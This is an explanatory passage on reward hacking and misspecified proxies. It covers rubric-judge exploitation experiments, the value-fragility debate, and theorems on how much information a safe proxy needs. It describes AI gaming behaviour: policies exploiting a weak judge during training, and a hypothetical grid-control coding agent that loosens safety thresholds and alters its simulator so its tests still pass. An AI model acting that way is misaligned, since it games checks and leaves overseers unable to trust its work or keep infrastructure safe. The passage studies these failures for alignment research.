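Suppose one answer leads by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four. With f = 0.5, both lead by 2 on average, but the standard deviation of the lead is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. Dropout therefore makes the reward for a one-criterion shortcut noisier but does not remove it. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why the method might help, not as an established mechanism.

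They trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much to run, scored the models on separate benchmarks as the gold judge. In the largest model's medical run without dropout, the gold score peaked around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score on the same benchmark kept rising to 72%. The table gives the gold scores for this model in percent.

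| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, average of steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, average of steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout reduced the decline but did not prevent it. In science, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a gold score of 67.5, ten points more than the best late average with dropout. Finding the peak requires a gold judge, so dropout is most useful to a developer who can't regularly check against one.

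In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered all aspects of quality. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated a prompt's answers did worst, with a late average of 27.0. That weighting may have concentrated the reward on the criteria the policy was learning to exploit.

Rubrics often state the same requirement several times. If three criteria repeat it and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping each group as a whole. This raised the late gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in the six comparisons they report.

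Most of these results come from single runs, and the one repeated configuration, the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine, gave conflicting results. In the later pair of runs, grouped dropout had a higher late average than ordinary dropout (25.9 against 23.1), which is the reported advantage of 2.8 points. In the earlier pair, ordinary dropout was ahead by 1.1 points (26.2 against 25.1). The two runs with ordinary dropout used the same settings but differed by 3.1 points, which is more than any medical gain in the table. The science gains of 6 to 7 points are harder to attribute to chance.

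These experiments do not test for harm that a rubric omits, because dropout can only vary criteria already in the rubric and the gold judge also scored answers against rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria for specific faults, changing the weights or updating rubrics during training, but have not tested these remedies.

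## Whether a small error in values can lose most of the value

The proxies in the experiments so far did limited damage, such as making a chatbot ramble or jamming a simulated motorway. A flawed proxy for human values might do far more if a very capable system used it to shape the whole future. Yudkowsky (2009) argues in *Value is Fragile* that such a flaw could destroy nearly all of the future's value. In his view, human value has many dimensions, and losing just one of several of them would leave the future almost worthless.

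Yudkowsky gives three cases. A mind with every human value except the dislike of boredom might find the single best experience and replay it forever. A mind that wanted the feeling of discovery or love, but did not care whether it had discovered or loved anything, would have only the feelings. A mind that pursued everything people care about except conscious experience might make discoveries that nobody enjoys, though he is not certain that this is possible.

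He worries that a value, once lost, will not return because no remaining agent will want to restore it, though he does not think every omission is fatal and would welcome a future full of beings he could not understand. Boredom, which leads humans to seek novelty, is a quirk of evolution that not every mind develops. Most agents that maximise something would explore just enough to find a good option and then repeat it.

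### Two claims about fragility

Yudkowsky's main claim is that a good future must be steered by a goal system that inherits human morals in reliable detail. Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, observes that readers easily take a broader lesson from him, that extreme optimisation of a slightly wrong utility function tends to end somewhere worthless or horrible. Yudkowsky's claim could be true just because a good world takes resources that agents with unrelated goals would spend on something else. It would not follow that agents with nearly human goals do just as badly.

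Carlsmith has seen nothing closer to a formal argument for the broader claim than the extremal form of Goodhart's law. If the proxy and the ideal utility function stop agreeing once an optimiser searches far beyond familiar options, the option with the highest proxy score is on average no better than a random one. A random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing, so almost all the value is lost. Carlsmith does not find this argument conclusive, because it leaves unexplained when and why the two functions stop agreeing.

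Whether strong selection has this effect depends on the kind of error. In the earlier results on Goodhart's law, heavy-tailed errors can eliminate the whole gain from selection, while independent normal errors always leave some of it. A proxy loses most of the value only if it is badly wrong about the option it picks or about the best option.

Carlsmith also notes that the argument should apply between one human and another, since it sets no minimum difference in values. Some of his friends would accept experience machines or endless repetition of the best moment, which by Yudkowsky's account would destroy all value. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure would each find the other's ideal universe nearly worthless. The argument would also imply that people can't trust even their own future selves, whose values will have shifted a little.

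The problem would be avoided if people converged on the same values after enough reflection, but Carlsmith calls this a strong hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He thinks plenty of humans would do much better than a machine that fills the universe with paperclips, the stock example of a worthless goal. If he is right, some differences in values are small enough that strong optimisation would not lose most of the value, and the argument still lacks a threshold for how large a difference must be.

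### What counts as a small error

Carlsmith cites the researcher Katja Grace, who points out that Yudkowsky's cases are small differences of a very particular kind, since each deletes a whole dimension of value. Grace doubts that every distance between a description of value and the real thing would be ruinous. Whether a given distance would be ruinous depends on how one measures it.

Armstrong's *On the fragility of values* gives a toy model in which a small error in the proxy loses all of the value. The full utility function U is the minimum of a hundred components, such as friendship, love and autonomy. The proxy V is the same minimum with autonomy left out. Suppose there are 100 units of resources and each component equals the amount spent on it. The best plan under U spends 1 unit on each component, so U is 1. An optimiser of V spends nothing on autonomy and about 1.01 units on each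 of the others, which raises V by about 1% but reduces U to zero.

The proxy is 99% complete as a list of values, but it gives 1.01 to an option worth nothing. Armstrong contrasts this with an error that changes the function's values only slightly. If someone adds to U any term that always lies between 0 and 1, maximising the sum loses at most 1 unit of U, which is little if one unit is small on U's scale. The same reasoning limits the loss from any proxy whose error is small everywhere. He concludes that values are fragile while people are defining them and fairly robust afterwards.

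A reader objected to Armstrong that something can be produced in large quantities even if nobody is trying to maximise it, as carbon dioxide is in the modern economy. Armstrong answered that this is rare, because industry mass-produces only a few of the possible molecules. They disagree about whether neglecting autonomy frees resources for something else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted features also has to assume that neglecting a feature frees resources for others.

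The size of the loss in this example depends heavily on defining value as the minimum. Suppose instead that value is the sum of the square roots of the same hundred amounts. The best plan still spends 1 unit on each, for a total of 100, and an optimiser that omits autonomy reaches 99.5, so the omission loses half a percent of the value instead of all of it. The minimum is also an implausible account of what people want. Another reader complained that it could rule out improving almost every component a thousandfold because one of them fell by a thousandth of a percent.

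### Multiplying instead of adding

A less extreme possibility is that the dimensions of value multiply. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* series, develops this idea. It sets the value of extinction at 0 and the value of the best future that humanity could feasibly reach at 1. A future is worth 0.3 if getting it for certain is as good as a gamble with a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. The essay calls a future "mostly great" if it is worth more than 0.5.

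The first row of the table is their example of six factors, and the other rows vary it.

| Scores on six factors | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99, 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| The same, with 0.03 raised to 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| All six at 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| All six at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.74 |

Averaging the factors in the first row gives a 22% loss of the future's value, while multiplying them gives a 98% loss. A single failed factor causes nearly all of the 98% loss. Small shortfalls also accumulate under multiplication, and in the last row the total loss is roughly their sum. The number of independent factors therefore matters a great deal. A hundred factors at 0.95 would leave only 0.6% of the value.

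Forethought's main model draws each of five factors uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and multiplies them to get the value of a future. Each factor averages 0.5, but the product averages about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile has a value of 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile, which represents the best feasible future, has a value of 0.48. About one future in 65 reaches at least half of that value.

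This result depends on the factors being independent. A society that treats one moral question carefully probably treats others carefully too. If all five factors always had the same level, the expected product would be 0.17, more than five times as high as with independent factors, and about 13% of futures would exceed 0.5.

Multiplying instead of adding need not change which futures are better. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and it puts all futures with positive factors in the same order. But the two accounts rank gambles differently, so they differ over how much of the value is lost. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view has the uncomfortable consequence that many futures that seem wonderful, even if certain, would be worse than a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction.

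They illustrate this with a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely on an unspoilt Earth or beyond it. This utopia could still fall far short of the best feasible future. If value grows with the number of flourishing lives, a civilisation that filled the galaxy might be worth billions of times more. The utopia's inhabitants might also treat digital minds badly, or act on a mistaken theory of well-being. None of these faults would have to make them unhappy. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse adds that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one need not be barren or hollow, since our own world without any suffering might be one.

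The essay supports the claim about steering. It is about how good the future is likely to be if people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes, whatever those are. An optimiser with nearly correct values is a different case, because it would try to raise most of the factors at once. Since the factors are multiplied together, one factor left near zero would then matter far more than slight errors in all of them.

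### Whether a learned model of values is close enough

Yudkowsky's cases resemble an incomplete list that someone wrote by hand. Grace argues that a learned model would make a different kind of error. Someone describing a face in words might forget the nostrils, but a face generated by a modern model, though imperfect, still looks very much like a face. A model that had learned human values from examples would be unlikely to omit consciousness altogether.

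Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that Yudkowsky and others at MIRI used to see two difficulties: writing down a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, and getting an AI to maximise it. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could already tell good outcomes from bad ones fairly reliably, and anyone could ask it to. Barnett concludes that the first problem is easier than MIRI had suggested. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about the values it describes.

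Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting human judgements. He thinks the hard part is getting values into a system's preferences, and that the complexity of those values makes it harder. In his view, better predictions help only as much as smoother ball bearings would help someone build a perpetual motion machine. Barnett answered that Yudkowsky had misread him, because his claim was about a function that people can consult, not what a superintelligence would understand.

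Neither reply settles whether such a function would stay accurate under optimisation. A proxy can score ordinary outcomes accurately and still overrate the ones an optimiser finds. Even for images, searching directly for the picture a network responds to most strongly often produces noise rather than a convincing example.

The medical rubric experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues give some evidence on both sides of this question. Exploitation of the weak judge grew during training, even though that judge had mostly agreed with the panel at the start, while exploitation of the strong judge did not grow. Better judgement made the proxy harder to exploit, at least with the amount of optimization in one training run.

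Barnett argues in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that the simplest explanation of GPT-4's good behaviour is that alignment generalises well, as many other properties of trained models do. He accepts that this does not show that systems smarter than humans will be easy to align. The evidence comes from models whose mistakes people could still see and correct.

### How much information a safe proxy needs

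Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, turn the dispute into a question about information. In their model, a designer gives an agent a proxy reward before the agent knows its environment. The agent then learns the environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both the proxy and the target are *consequentialist*, the paper's term for objectives that score only the outcome, regardless of how the agent brought it about.

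They define catastrophe by two baselines:

- The **contemporary value** is the best expected target value of a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the target. A robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.
- The **primordial value** is the best expected target value from fully optimising a reward function that contains no information about the target. A superintelligent robot that maximised an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world beyond recognition.

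Performance is catastrophic if the expected target value falls below a threshold between the two baselines. The threshold may be as high as the contemporary value, in which case any expected loss from the starting point counts as catastrophic. "Catastrophe" is the right word only if the gap between the baselines is wide. The paper gives reasons to expect a wide gap, but the theorem does not establish one. Yudkowsky's claim about steering is therefore close to a premise of the argument.

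In one example, a utility company uses a coding agent to run an energy grid, and the proxy measures how many outages occur and how many simulation tests the code passes. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. An incompetent agent could not have done this, because it would struggle to get any change accepted. The company could rule out this failure once someone had thought of it, but there are too many possible failures to list.

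The theorem gives the least information about the target that a safe proxy must contain. Write T for the safety threshold, q for the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, and a for the *attainability*, the average probability that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, taken for the outcome where this is highest. Then

information in bits ≥ (1/a) × [ T log₂(T/q) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − q)) ]

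A simple case shows where the two factors come from. Suppose that each outcome has a 1% chance of being safe, and that the outcomes are divided at random into 1,000 groups. Only one group will turn out to be within the agent's reach, and the agent will take the outcome in it with the highest proxy score. The designer does not know which group this will be, so the proxy has to work well in all of them. Raising the chance from 1% to 50% that a group's top-scoring outcome is safe takes at least 2.3 bits per group, or about 2,300 bits in all.

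For the coding agent, an outcome is a long record of prompts, data and logs. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer would need to specify millions or billions of outcomes to be sure that some were attainable, which is more data than any designer could supply.

The formula can also give much smaller numbers. With a billion groups and q at one in a million, the bound is about 9 billion bits, or roughly a gigabyte, which is easy to store. To require a terabyte per group with a threshold of 0.5, q would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. That is conceivable if almost every possible record is noise, because the acceptable share then shrinks exponentially with the record's length. But a short rule might exclude most of the noise, and the theorem assumes that no such rule exists.

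### Why limited capability can do better

A companion result, which Marklund and colleagues call *Goldilocks' Law*, concerns an agent that does not optimise fully. It maximises

λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL(policy ‖ baseline)

where the baseline chooses at random among the best uninformed policies and λ is the optimisation pressure. However few bits the designer can supply, there is some proxy within that limit and some λ above zero for which the agent does better than the contemporary value. The only condition is that some of the baseline's policies sometimes turn out better than others.

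For small λ, the gain in target value is approximately λ times the covariance between proxy and target across the baseline's policies. The designer needs to supply very little information to make this covariance slightly positive, but the same proxy can be disastrous at high λ, where the agent reaches outcomes about which the designer supplied no information. This generalizes the rise and fall in Gao and colleagues' curves. The theorem shows that a suitable proxy and λ exist but not how to find them, and the guaranteed gain may be tiny.

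### Which assumptions carry the conclusion

The first theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the reward of any other. Aouad and colleagues make the same simplifying assumption. Real people value similar outcomes similarly, so someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike most others.

A second theorem relaxes the assumption by sorting outcomes into cells. Outcomes in the same cell have the same reward, and different cells remain independent. The bound keeps its form, but *a* now measures how often the agent can reach some outcome in a cell. Marklund and colleagues argue that this changes little, because similar outcomes tend to be either all attainable or all unattainable. That is doubtful for broad cells. If one cell were "the grid runs normally", a capable agent could nearly always reach some outcome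 in it. The multiplier 1/*a* would then be close to 1, and a few bits might be enough.

A proxy can also get information from sources other than a designer's list. A reward model built on a language model starts from a model trained on a vast amount of text about what people want. If the information from that text counts towards the total, as the definition seems to allow, Barnett's observation is relevant again, because a short instruction to consult such a model could bring in far more information than the instruction contains. It is a separate question whether this is the right information for outcomes that nobody has written about.

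The restriction to outcomes matters even more. An objective that scores actions directly can reward an agent for doing nothing, or for following a fixed harmless policy. Specifying such an objective requires no information about the target, yet it secures the contemporary value, so the bound does not apply. The KL term in Goldilocks' Law similarly rewards staying close to the baseline whatever the outcome. Marklund and colleagues give training by imitation as another example of an objective that evaluates actions. The drawback is that very capable AI is appealing largely because we could reward it for results, such as a cure for cancer, that nobody knows how to achieve.

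The argument also requires the proxy to stay fixed. In the example with 1,000 groups, the designer needs 2,300 bits only because the proxy has to cover every group in advance. A designer who could wait until the attainable group was known would need 2.3 bits. Marklund and colleagues accept that continual updating should do better than a fixed proxy. People could correct the agent as they watch it act, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn about people's wishes from its environment.

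Updating the proxy helps only while people can still change it. Grace makes a similar point about the original fragility argument, which she thinks relies on an AI that takes over suddenly and never changes its initial values. If AI systems gain influence gradually, the outcome depends on whether people correct errors faster than the systems' influence grows, and she had seen little analysis of that. The theorem also does not directly cover most systems in use, which developers train for a limited time and then deploy with fixed parameters. Such a system does not explicitly optimise any reward once deployed, but Marklund and colleagues leave open whether it might behave as if it did.
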